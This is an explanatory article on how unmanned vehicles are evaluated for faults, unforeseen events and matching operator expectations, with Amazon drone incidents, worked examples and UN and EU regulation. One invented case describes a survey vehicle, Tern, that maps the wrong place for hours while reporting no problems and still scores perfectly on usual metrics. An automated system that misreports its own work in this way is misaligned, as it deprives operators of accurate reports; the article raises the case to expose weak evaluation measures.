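# How unmanned vehicles are judged on unforeseen events and errors, and on doing what their operators expect

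## What counts as an unforeseen event, and what is being judged?

An unmanned vehicle is a vehicle that nobody aboard controls. Examples include delivery drones, driverless boats and submersibles, planetary rovers, and robotaxis, which count even when they carry passengers because the passengers don't drive. The operator is the person elsewhere who plans, supervises or at least answers for what the vehicle does. Software handles the moment-to-moment driving or flying, and its designers prepare it for the situations they can list.

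An unforeseen event is one that was not listed in advance, such as a part breaking, a camera image fooling the software, or a crane appearing where there was none the day before. Two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same incident without either being mistaken, because one asks whether anyone got hurt and the other asks whether the vehicle did what its manual had led her to expect.

### Supervisory control and the operating envelope

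Engineers call the usual division of work between person and machine supervisory control. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, describe it as two loops. In one, the machine senses the world, acts on it and senses again. In the other, a person monitors the machine and the mission and adjusts the automation if necessary. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, follow the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the person's share into five jobs: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result for the next plan.

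A delivery drone fits this description well. People choose the route and height, the aircraft follows them, and someone at a desk watches and steps in if needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed making the desk job a legal role, the "flight coordinator", who may oversee several aircraft at once, according to AirData, a drone software vendor. The proposed rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Most commercial drones now need an individual waiver for such flights, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

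The term applies only loosely to robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. Futurism put the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, which is more than forty per agent, so nobody is watching every trip. The agents answer requests from the car's software, and Waymo calls their answers advice, which the software may use or reject. Philip Koopman, a long-standing critic of the industry's safety claims, disputes this account in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He holds that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that we should examine whether the car and assistants together are acceptably safe. On either view, people at the company still do the planning, because they decide where, when and in what weather the cars run.

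Those decisions have to stay within the operating envelope, the conditions for which the designers built the automation. For road vehicles, this is called the operational design domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California's regulators, covers every type of road from freeways to driveways within a mapped area, with any speed limit, at any hour, and in any rain or fog. It mainly excludes widespread snow or ice on the roadway. Waymo has designed its cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state that is usually a stop, if they meet conditions outside the limits in force.

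An envelope of this kind lists conditions and covers few events, so whether a vehicle is inside its envelope is a separate question from whether its designers foresaw the event. A mattress or a sinkhole on a dry freeway at noon is inside every limit that Waymo names, while a snowstorm forecast two days earlier takes the car outside its envelope.

### Faults, errors and events

A fault is a defect or breakdown in the vehicle's own hardware, software or communications, such as a dead motor or a lost radio link. Faults are the easiest problems to define, and road-vehicle engineers have long-established standards for them, the ISO 26262 series.

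But a vehicle can also do the wrong thing while every part works as its makers intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit to what the technology can do. The circumstance on the road that activates it is called the triggering condition. ISO concedes that one could read such insufficiencies as a kind of systematic fault, so the line between a fault and an error without a fault is partly a convention about which engineering methods apply.

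A flight test in Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell an error from an unforeseen event. Amazon was testing how its MK30 delivery drone lands in a contingency. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), staff deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest. It then made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and fell to the ground. Amazon reported no mechanical failure or malfunction beforehand. That rules out a motor fault, but it hardly settles whether the ascent came from a defect in the code or from code that worked as written in a state its programmers had never considered.

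In other cases the cause is outside the vehicle, but the design should have provided for it. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the Board's records, describes how another MK30 flew into a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The drone was flying a planned route at about 200 feet, in calm air, daylight and ten miles' visibility. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day, and they saw no obstruction when they did so at about 6:58 that morning. Between 7:30 and 8:00 a construction crew raised the crane to a height that its operator later estimated at 197 feet. The drone hit the crane at 9:49.

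A crane on a building site is foreseeable, but Amazon's procedure for finding obstructions left a gap of several hours, during which the crane went up. Afterwards the company told CNN, in a statement that DroneDJ reprinted, that it was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Those two statements are compatible, because an aircraft can be free of faults while the procedures for operating it have a gap. Whether the aircraft's sensors should have detected the boom is a separate question, and the factual record gives no probable cause.

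Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that there will always be events nobody imagined, however hard engineers try to foresee them. People will invent new objects after the vehicle goes into service, and owners will use it in places its developers never considered. Conditions will combine in too many ways to enumerate in tests, and attackers will look for weaknesses the developers missed. The paper opens with a picture from Japan in 2011, in which motorists meet a tsunami wave on the road, make U-turns and drive away.

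Their list also includes unlikely events that developers knowingly skip to save time and money, which belong in the same group as the crane. Even the tsunami is a doubtful case, since Japan has warning sirens for tsunamis. Whether an event was "left out" or "never imagined" depends on who was doing the imagining and how hard they looked. The distinction matters a great deal for blame but much less for how the vehicle behaves in the moment, because either way the software has no response prepared for that particular event. It makes sense to call both kinds unforeseen events, meaning situations that the design did not provide for, whether or not someone could have foreseen them.

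### How testing moves an event from unknown to known

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two questions. Do the developers know of the scenario? And does it cause hazardous behaviour? Earlier descriptions of the scheme, such as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), use the plainer words "safe" and "unsafe" for the second. The standard covers only road vehicles, but its four quadrants carry over to drones easily enough:

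| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A crane at flight height, after a collision has exposed the problem | A mapped crane that the planned route avoids |
| **Unknown** | A crane at flight height, before anyone on the project has thought of one | An odd new structure far below the flight path |

Searching for scenarios through test drives, simulation or monitoring vehicles in service moves them from unknown to known in this table, but does not make anything safer by itself. A known unsafe scenario becomes safe only when somebody takes one of the options listed in the standard's headings, which are to modify the system, restrict what it may do, or hand authority to a person.

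No search can find every scenario in the unknown and unsafe quadrant, so the standard requires a different kind of evidence there. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but for unknown ones they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. They also warn that the size of a quadrant represents only the number of scenarios in it, not how often they occur or how severe their outcomes are. Eliminating a thousand rare scenarios that cause minor damage may therefore reduce harm less than eliminating one common scenario in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian.

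A scenario that the developers classified as safe may also become unsafe after release if traffic rules or the surroundings change. This is one reason the standard requires them to plan for field monitoring.

The Tolleson collisions show why it matters what "known" means. After the first impact, the crane operator stopped work to look at the damage, and while he was looking, a second MK30 hit the same crane. By then someone on the site knew about the conflict between the drones and the crane, but nobody had changed the drones' route. The inspections Amazon added should make such encounters rarer, but they do not change what a drone does when it encounters a crane the inspectors missed.

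Another weakness is that one axis of the table depends on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision. The quadrants describe a set of scenarios and what developers know about them, so judging what one vehicle did on one occasion requires other tools.

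### Three tests and one crane

Three tests apply to a single response. The vehicle coped if the outcome was acceptable. The response was appropriate if it suited the actual situation. It matched expectations if the vehicle did what its operator predicted.

Coping is the most familiar of the things being judged. Pina and colleagues observe that the most popular measure of teams of people and machines is mission effectiveness, or how well a team achieves its goals, but that this measure often doesn't show what went wrong or what to improve. ISO separates safety from expectation. According to a note in the standard, behaviour that the developer intended and that poses no unreasonable risk "might not match the driver's expectation".

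An operator can predict how a vehicle will respond to an event that nobody foresaw, because her prediction can be conditional. She needs an idea of what the vehicle does when it meets something missing from its map, but she doesn't need to expect the particular object, such as a crane. Researchers call her understanding of the automation a mental model, and they call a conflict between that model and the vehicle's behaviour an automation surprise.

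An invented case shows that the three tests can give different results. A delivery drone is cruising at 60 metres over a town, and its map doesn't show a tower crane that builders put up that morning. The operator has eight other flights on her screen. According to the manual, a drone that meets an unmapped obstacle stops, hovers for thirty seconds and flies back the way it came.

Suppose first that the crane's jib, its long horizontal arm, is standing still. The drone stops well short, hovers and turns back. The response is expected because she predicted it, and appropriate because nothing is moving towards the drone and the way home is clear. The customer waits longer for the parcel. If a freak gust then throws the drone onto a parked car, the outcome is bad, but turning back was still right.

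Now suppose the jib swings towards the drone, which still stops and hovers in its path for thirty seconds. The operator expects this behaviour, but it is inappropriate. If the crane driver happens to stop the jib ten metres away, nothing is damaged, and anyone who scores only outcomes will record a success.

In another case, the jib swings as before, but the drone moves sideways out of its reach and lands on an empty flat roof. A recent software update added this manoeuvre, and the operator never read about it. The response is appropriate but unexpected, and on her screen the drone appears to be falling over the building site. Because she doesn't understand the manoeuvre, she may order the drone to climb and send it straight into the jib.

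In the last case, the jib is again stationary. The software misclassifies the gap between the jib and the load hanging below it as open sky, and the drone flies through, over the workers. The operator expected it to stop. The response is unexpected and inappropriate, even if, with luck, it causes no injury or damage.

The three results are logically independent, though in service they probably tend to go together, since suitable responses usually end better than unsuitable ones. The remedies still differ. The hovering drone needs new software, because training its operator won't move it out of the jib's path. The drone that landed on the roof doesn't need to fly differently; its operator needed to know about the update.

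### Whose expectations?

A robotaxi's operator has expectations of how it will behave, and so do its passenger, the driver behind it, the pedestrian at the crossing and the police officer directing traffic around a crash. Regulators and companies already deal with some of these groups separately. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated safety plan for passengers. An application by Waymo for driverless testing included a protocol for dealing with the police.

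These expectations can conflict. A robotaxi that stops at a confusing scene may do what its remote staff predicted and still surprise the driver behind, who then hits it. All of these expectations can affect safety, but the operator's are the main concern in judging an unmanned vehicle, because the operator decides beforehand whether to send it and, when it does something odd, whether to step in.

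## Which measures score how well a vehicle copes with an event or a fault?

A score based on outcomes can treat different results as equal, although coping looks like the easiest of the three tests to score because anyone can count the missions that ended well. Pina and colleagues describe an experiment in which people directed several robots to collect objects from a maze against the clock. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. A team that collected ten objects and lost two robots therefore scored 8, the same as a team that collected eight objects and lost none, though the results would not be equal to someone who had to pay for the robots.

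Missions can also succeed because people adapt to make up for flaws in the design, as Donmez, Pina and Cummings point out in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*. For example, if a drone keeps pulling to the left but its operator corrects it each time and every parcel arrives, the success rate will not show the fault.

This is why Pina and colleagues, then at MIT, sorted the available measures into five classes. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using at least one measure from each.

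| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well people and vehicles achieved the goal | Objects collected minus robots lost |
| Platform behaviour efficiency | What the vehicle's automation does | How long the vehicle can run unattended |
| Human behaviour efficiency | The operator's attention, decisions and actions | Time taken to detect an error |
| Human behaviour precursors | The operator's state beforehand | Workload, fatigue |
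| Collaborative metrics | How people and vehicles work together | Trust, the operator's mental model |

They then checked their laboratory's past experiments against the list. The laboratory had measured mission effectiveness and human reaction times fairly consistently, but had neglected collaboration and how operators divide their attention. Many of the measures it used were so closely correlated that some were redundant.

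Choosing a measure within a class is still a matter of judgement. In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Donmez and Cummings tried to make the choice more systematic by scoring each measure. They rated how well it met each criterion, weighted the ratings by the criteria's importance, added them up, and subtracted a similar total for costs. They gave two versions of the method to 31 human factors practitioners, who had to choose workload measures for a hypothetical experiment. For most of them, the methods suggested what they had already picked.

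### What a vehicle can assess about itself

Pina and colleagues divide platform behaviour into four parts. Usability is how easily people can learn and use the automation. Adequacy is whether it is accurate and reliable enough to support the operator, and autonomy is its ability to function independently. Self-awareness is how accurately it can assess itself, so even an accurate battery gauge provides a little of it.

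Self-awareness is the part of the MIT taxonomy that relates most directly to faults. The three criteria for self-awareness come from *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues. The first is whether the software accurately represents the vehicle's built-in limits, such as the range of its sonar. The second is whether it monitors the vehicle's health and progress and detects when they depart from normal. The third is how effectively it detects faults, isolates them (works out which part is responsible) and recovers from them.

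Steinfeld and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a rover on the Moon. Its operator on Earth can't come and free a stuck wheel, and even advice may take considerable time to arrive. The rover's software has to consider both facts when deciding whether to call for help. More generally, the worse a robot is at recognising its own trouble, the more a person has to watch it.

The three criteria are qualitative, though, so two evaluators could reasonably disagree about the same vehicle, and many engineers wanted a numerical score.

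### Ranking vehicles by level

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented a well-known Air Force autonomy scale in a paper subtitled "How the Heck do you Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?" The paper appeared in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002), the proceedings of a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute. The scale runs from 0, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, for full autonomy. Levels 3 and 4 depend on how an aircraft responds to faults and events during the flight, and the levels above them also depend on cooperation between aircraft and knowledge of the battlefield.

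A ladder like this makes most sense if vehicles gain abilities in order, and they may not. A drone that flies well in formation could still respond badly to a failed motor. Young (2007) reports that a NASA programme planning high-altitude, long-endurance science flights found the Air Force levels too numerous and too nuanced for its missions.

A working group of US government agencies and contractors then built a framework that scores a vehicle on the complexity of its missions and environment, as well as its independence from people. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) justify the two added measures with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but would not be called highly autonomous by anyone.

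Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed scores. Huang and colleagues say the three axes could also be averaged into a single index, but that the result would probably be over-simplified. They note that averaging can mislead even within one axis. If a vehicle scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour, its average is 5, but a vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly may be unable to carry out complex behaviour at all, so they recommend using the lower score in such a case. The same reasoning applies to faults. A drone that scores 8 for navigation and 2 for fault handling has the same average as one that scores 5 for both, but only the first is likely to fly to the far side of a valley and then crash when a motor fails.

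Huang and colleagues' formula for environmental complexity also can't rank vehicles when an unforeseen event incapacitates them or leaves them with no acceptable choice, which is when an owner most wants to compare them. The formula divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would meet its objectives. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction is acceptable and the ratio is 1. If no choice is acceptable, the ratio is infinite. If the robot is incapacitated, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which Huang and colleagues call undefined.

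War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* rejects the search for a unified scale, arguing that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision being automated. Insaurralde and Lane (2014), in *Metric assessment of autonomous capabilities in unmanned maritime vehicles*, also found no agreement on which aspects of unmanned maritime vehicles to evaluate.

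Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, proposes a definition of autonomy that is closer to coping, based on a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, whatever means it uses. An evaluator can use it to compare very different vehicles, but because it leaves out the means, it gives an engineer little help in finding what went wrong inside one of them.

Levels are still useful. Huang and colleagues intend the summary scores for writing requirements and for communication, and the detailed scores for testing. A navy can reasonably specify a vehicle's level in a contract, but to find out how that vehicle responds to a jammed thruster, testers have to jam one and time the response.

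### Following one fault from onset to recovery

In a paper in the same NIST proceedings, Ricardo Sanz and Alexander Meystel divide fault handling into three stages: detection and isolation (finding the problem), diagnosis (identifying its cause) and management (devising a way round it). An evaluator can measure each stage if they also record when the fault began and what the vehicle could do afterwards.

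In an invented example, a survey vehicle with four thrusters is mapping the seabed at 1.5 metres per second, 30 metres from a rock face. Old fishing line starts to wind around one thruster, and the vehicle begins to slide towards the rock at 0.3 metres per second. The thruster's motor works harder against the line, so the current it draws rises from its normal level by 0.1 amps every second. The software sounds an alarm when the current has stayed more than 2 amps above normal for five seconds. The current reaches that level after 20 seconds, so the alarm sounds at 25 seconds.

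At this point the cause could be a blockage, a worn bearing or a bad current sensor. The software briefly reverses the thruster, compares the vehicle's motion with what a healthy thruster would produce, and correctly identifies a blockage 40 seconds after onset. Two seconds later it switches off the thruster and starts sharing the work among the other three. At 70 seconds the vehicle is holding its position, and soon afterwards it resumes the survey at 0.9 metres per second.

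| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from onset to alarm | 25 seconds |
| Diagnosis | Time from alarm to correct diagnosis | 15 seconds |
| Response | Time from diagnosis to first corrective action | 2 seconds |
| Safe state | Time from onset to stable control | 70 seconds |
| Recovery | Share of normal speed retained | 60% |

Whether 70 seconds is good depends on how long the vehicle had. At 0.3 metres per second it would have reached the rock after 100 seconds, so it stopped with 9 metres to spare. If the rock had been 20 metres away, the vehicle would have hit it after 67 seconds, even with the software reacting just as quickly. A time to a safe state therefore means little without the time available.

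Engineers can also use the breakdown to see which stages to improve. Detection took 25 seconds, and steadying the vehicle after the thruster was off took another 28. The software took only 2 seconds to act on its diagnosis, so halving that time would save only one second.

Capability retained is the hardest of these measures to reduce to one number, because a fault can reduce some abilities more than others. The vehicle kept 60% of its speed. But suppose it could hold a straight course in a cross-current of 0.6 metres per second with four thrusters, and only 0.2 metres per second with three. It has then kept a third of that ability, and its operator needs to know this if the tide is about to turn. Sanz and Meystel give the example of a car controller that keeps the car stable with a broken tyre, which is a success for stability but doesn't show how far the car can still go.

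The timeline works for outside events as well as faults, but someone has to decide when the event began. At Tolleson, the crane went up about two hours before the first collision, and Amazon's inspection procedure missed it for all that time. The crane presumably came within range of the drone's sensors only seconds before the collision. The first interval measures the company's procedure and the second measures the aircraft's perception, so an evaluator who reports a "detection time" should specify which one it is.

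### Missed faults and aborted missions

Over many missions, a detector will miss some faults and raise some false alarms. The missed-fault rate is the share of faults that it fails to detect in time. The false-alarm rate, counted by mission, is the share of fault-free missions with an alarm.

Lowering the threshold usually improves the first and worsens the second. Suppose the survey vehicle's owner becomes more cautious and has it abandon its mission and surface at any thruster alarm. Of 1,000 missions, 20 involve a real thruster fault. The owner's engineers replay the recorded currents with the threshold at 2 amps and then at 1 amp.

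| | 2 amps | 1 amp |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Healthy missions aborted | 10 of 980 (1%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Alarms that were real | 16 of 26 (62%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |

The lower threshold catches three more faults but aborts 39 more healthy missions, or 13 for each extra fault caught. If an aborted mission wastes $20,000 of ship time, those 13 cost $260,000, so the lower threshold is worth adopting if a missed fault costs more than that on average. It suits an owner who expects to lose $500,000 from each missed fault, but not one with a cheap vehicle who expects to lose $100,000. Because the better setting depends on the owner's losses, any single "accuracy" figure for a fault detector can be misleading.

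The sum leaves out how people react to false alarms, which make up almost three in four alarms at 1 amp. Pina and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, note that people tend to reject automation they don't trust. An operator who has seen a dozen false alarms may override a real one, and the fault still counts as detected even though nobody acted on it.

Average detection time can also mislead, because it leaves out missed faults. Suppose the software took 25 seconds to detect each of the 16 faults it found with the threshold at 2 amps. At 1 amp, it detects those same faults in 15 seconds each, because the current has less far to rise. It also detects three faults it previously missed, but these develop slowly, as when bearings wear gradually, and each takes 90 seconds to detect. The average over all 19 faults rises to about 27 seconds, even though the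 software detects 16 of them sooner and three for the first time. A report that gives detection times should therefore give the number of misses beside them.

Getting enough data is also difficult. Donmez and colleagues, writing about people who monitor automation, observe that critical signals are so rare in most fields that an operator may go a whole career without one. A realistic experiment therefore can't include enough of them for statistical analysis without a very large number of participants. Testing the automation itself presents much the same difficulty.

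Engineers can get round part of this problem by introducing faults in a simulator or a test tank, but they need to introduce quite a lot of them. If a detector catches all 20 of 20 introduced faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Engineers can also introduce only the faults they have thought of, so scoring a vehicle on events that nobody listed requires other methods.

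### Neglect tolerance and the vehicle that never calls

All the measures in the timeline need a known fault with a known starting time. Neglect tolerance is a more general measure that needs neither. Steinfeld and colleagues define it as the time for which people can neglect a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If P(t) is the robot's performance t minutes after the operator last attended to it, and P_min is the lowest acceptable performance, then neglect tolerance is the longest time for which P(t) stays at or above P_min.

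The measure appeals to anyone who wants one person to look after many vehicles. But Steinfeld and colleagues say that it reflects the difficulty of the task, the user interface and the user as well as the vehicle. They consider it useful only for an overall picture of a robot's autonomy, not for details such as how the robot fails.

That last limitation is serious. For example, two survey vehicles, Heron and Tern, might run identical eight-hour missions. Both estimate their position underwater from speed and heading (dead reckoning), and the error grows by 5 metres an hour. The map they are making is useless if the position is off by more than 10 metres.

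Heron surfaces every two hours for a satellite fix and waits for its operator to confirm the corrected position. The operator spends eight minutes on each of the three confirmations, a total of 24 minutes, or 5% of the mission. Tern requests no input from its operator. After two hours its position error exceeds the 10-metre limit, and it spends the next six hours mapping the seabed in the wrong place while reporting no problems.

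If the evaluator measures performance by distance covered, Tern has a neglect tolerance of at least eight hours and Heron has two, because Heron waits on the surface when its operator doesn't answer. If the measure is positional accuracy, both have two hours. The ranking therefore depends on the performance measure, and distance is easier to log than positional accuracy.

Other common measures have the same weakness. Steinfeld and colleagues would call a system designed for full autonomy 80% effective if it completes its task but a person has to intervene 20% of the time. By this measure, Heron is 95% effective and Tern is 100% effective, as long as nobody checks the map. The ALFUS framework includes the ratio of human intervention time to mission time among its measures of independence, and Tern also gets a perfect score on that. Intervention response time, the delay before an operator steps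 in, doesn't reveal Tern's problem either, because Steinfeld and colleagues start timing when the operator recognises the problem or the robot first requests assistance, and neither happens on Tern's mission.

An evaluator can find the problem Tern didn't report only by checking its work against an independent record, perhaps by comparing its map with the known position of a wreck. The evaluator can then count how many times the vehicle needed help and how many of those times it reported. Heron reported three out of three and Tern none out of one. Steinfeld and colleagues describe a related count of "awareness violations", occasions when a system should have given people a piece of information and didn't. They recommend it for studying incidents afterwards, when investigators can establish what the operator ought to have been told.

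A vehicle could get a perfect score on that count by calling the operator constantly, so a second measure is needed. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest counting the interruptions that operators rate as non-critical. How many vehicles one person can serve depends partly on that number. Keeping it low while still letting the vehicle call when necessary requires software that can estimate in advance how likely the vehicle is to fail.

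## By what standard is a response called appropriate to the situation?

A vehicle can detect a problem quickly and recover well but still have done the wrong thing. Evaluators use four kinds of standard to judge the response itself: written rules, the behaviour of a defined human driver, ratings by human judges, and the operator's purpose in sending the vehicle out. The same response can meet one standard and fail another.

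### Written rules

Rules are easiest to apply when they contain numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union, has a numerical rule for traffic that cuts in. It uses the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

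v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the automated vehicle's maximum braking, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation's values are 6 m/s² for β, 0.1 seconds for ρ and 0.3 seconds for τ. If the car is closing at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Below that limit, the car may soften the collision instead of avoiding it, but only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer. A shuttle bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard, so its limit at the same closing speed is 3.63 seconds.

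Two examiners with a test track should reach the same verdict under this rule. But a precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the same regulation requires the vehicle to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A robotaxi that arrives at 60 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 40 satisfies that rule, while one that arrives at 27 and hits at 10 doesn't, although the first impact has 16 times the energy. Other clauses fill part of the gap, because the regulation also requires safe speeds and "anticipatory behaviour" around hidden pedestrians, but it sets no number for either. (The Commission has since amended the regulation, so these are the figures of the 2022 text.)

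Unforeseen events are even harder to write rules for, because no list of numbers can cover an event that nobody imagined. The European regulation does require a vehicle to handle "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, and it requires manufacturers to generate scenarios beyond the ones it lists.

Rules for ships and aircraft have long allowed exceptions for emergencies. The international collision regulations of 1972 let a ship depart from the rules if special circumstances make that necessary to avoid immediate danger. The US rules for small drones let the remote pilot break any of them as far as an in-flight emergency requires. Both exceptions rely on a person's judgement, which software replaces on a driverless boat. If the boat breaks the rules by turning the wrong way to avoid a capsized dinghy, the exception gives an evaluator little help in deciding whether the turn was appropriate.

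Applying road traffic law also takes judgement. The UN's new rules for automated driving require vehicles to obey local traffic law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objects that such laws often call for discretion and so can't serve as an objective test. A driver who crosses a solid line to get round a fallen tree has probably done the right thing, and most people would justify it by saying that any sensible driver would have done the same.

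### The competent and careful human driver

The comparison with a sensible driver is now part of international regulation. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global framework for self-driving vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle in the January draft was that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) reported the same comparison with a competent driver when the forum adopted the rules.

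There are two texts because the forum works under two treaties, and neither text had immediate legal force everywhere. Countries have to write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law before it binds anyone. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't. Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of its treaty's members object within the six months set by a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July.

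Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make roads safer than they would be without them. British courts already applied a similar standard to human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and the court must consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about. A motorist who speeds past a school as children are leaving can therefore be careless even if no child steps into the road.

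A competent and careful driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the phrase doesn't specify whether the comparison applies to each response or to the whole record. A fleet might injure half as many people per mile as careful drivers do and still make mistakes that such drivers hardly ever make, such as driving past stopped school buses, as Waymo's cars did in Texas. The European regulation puts more weight on the whole record. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of manual driving in comparable conditions, and suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible limit. An overall measure helps a regulator decide whether to allow a fleet on the roads, but it can't determine whether a particular car should have braked sooner.

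The industry and a leading consumer group both criticized the draft rules for lacking a measurable standard. In comments to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in February 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the draft neither defined the driver's level of performance nor explained how to show that a vehicle matched it. The Alliance still supported ratifying the rules, but wanted measurable criteria for particular scenarios instead of the comparison with a driver. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison "foundational as a general concept" but insufficient without objective criteria that let a regulator check compliance. It worried mainly that manufacturers would end up judging their own compliance.

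The UN working groups responded with guidance that leaves the choice of method open. GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the forum's papers, lists a British proposal of 31 May 2026 in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under it, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking national differences into account. A related proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes two kinds of method. One compares the vehicle with a reference driver, and the other looks at behaviour, which presumably means checking for things careful drivers do, such as slowing down when they can't see round an obstruction. The proposal doesn't presume that either is better, and it lets manufacturers combine them. The guidance was still a draft in September, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global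 Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption at the March 2027 session.

Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard by comparing their cars with two different drivers. That flexibility is reasonable while the research is new, but it makes the check on each manufacturer's choice very important.

### What a safety case has to show

The UN rules put that check in a document called a safety case. Sidley defines it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

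A hypothetical robotaxi company claims that its car responds to a child running out from between parked vehicles at least as well as a competent and careful driver. Its evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters, 200 track runs with a dummy, and records of similar moments from its test fleet. To connect this evidence to the claim, the company has to explain where it got the reference driver it compares the car with, why the simulated cameras detect a small child about as well as real ones do, and why the 10,000 encounters include enough dangerous ones. An auditor who doubts the simulated cameras can ask for more track runs at dusk. If the reference driver takes two seconds to react, the auditor should reject the comparison regardless of the simulation results, because that is too slow for a competent and careful driver.

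Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after release and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. According to Bennett Jones, a vehicle can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This makes the safety case easier to trust, because until the manufacturer issues an update, vehicles on the road run the same software that the auditors examined.

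The draft set some requirements for driving itself, including that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause" a collision. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements among them. The Alliance objected that the ban on causing collisions is absolute, so it makes no allowance for blocked sensors, stopping distances or other people's unpredictable behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from the engineering society SAE on collisions during testing. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of each one and, if its system played a part, show before approval what it had done about the causes.

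All this produces a much better record of why a company believes its vehicle is safe. But the company still needs a driver model it can simulate to work out what a careful driver would have done when a child ran into the road.

### Turning a careful driver into a model

UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways, includes a simple model driver. When another car begins to cut in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity. The response time is fixed, whereas real people react sooner to some events than to others. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the response time. If a cyclist drifts slowly towards a car's lane, for example, the danger doesn't begin at a single moment.

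Waymo tries to solve this problem with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conditions* (Engström and colleagues, 2024) describes how the response time works. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) added the evasive manoeuvre in a study of reconstructed fatal crashes.

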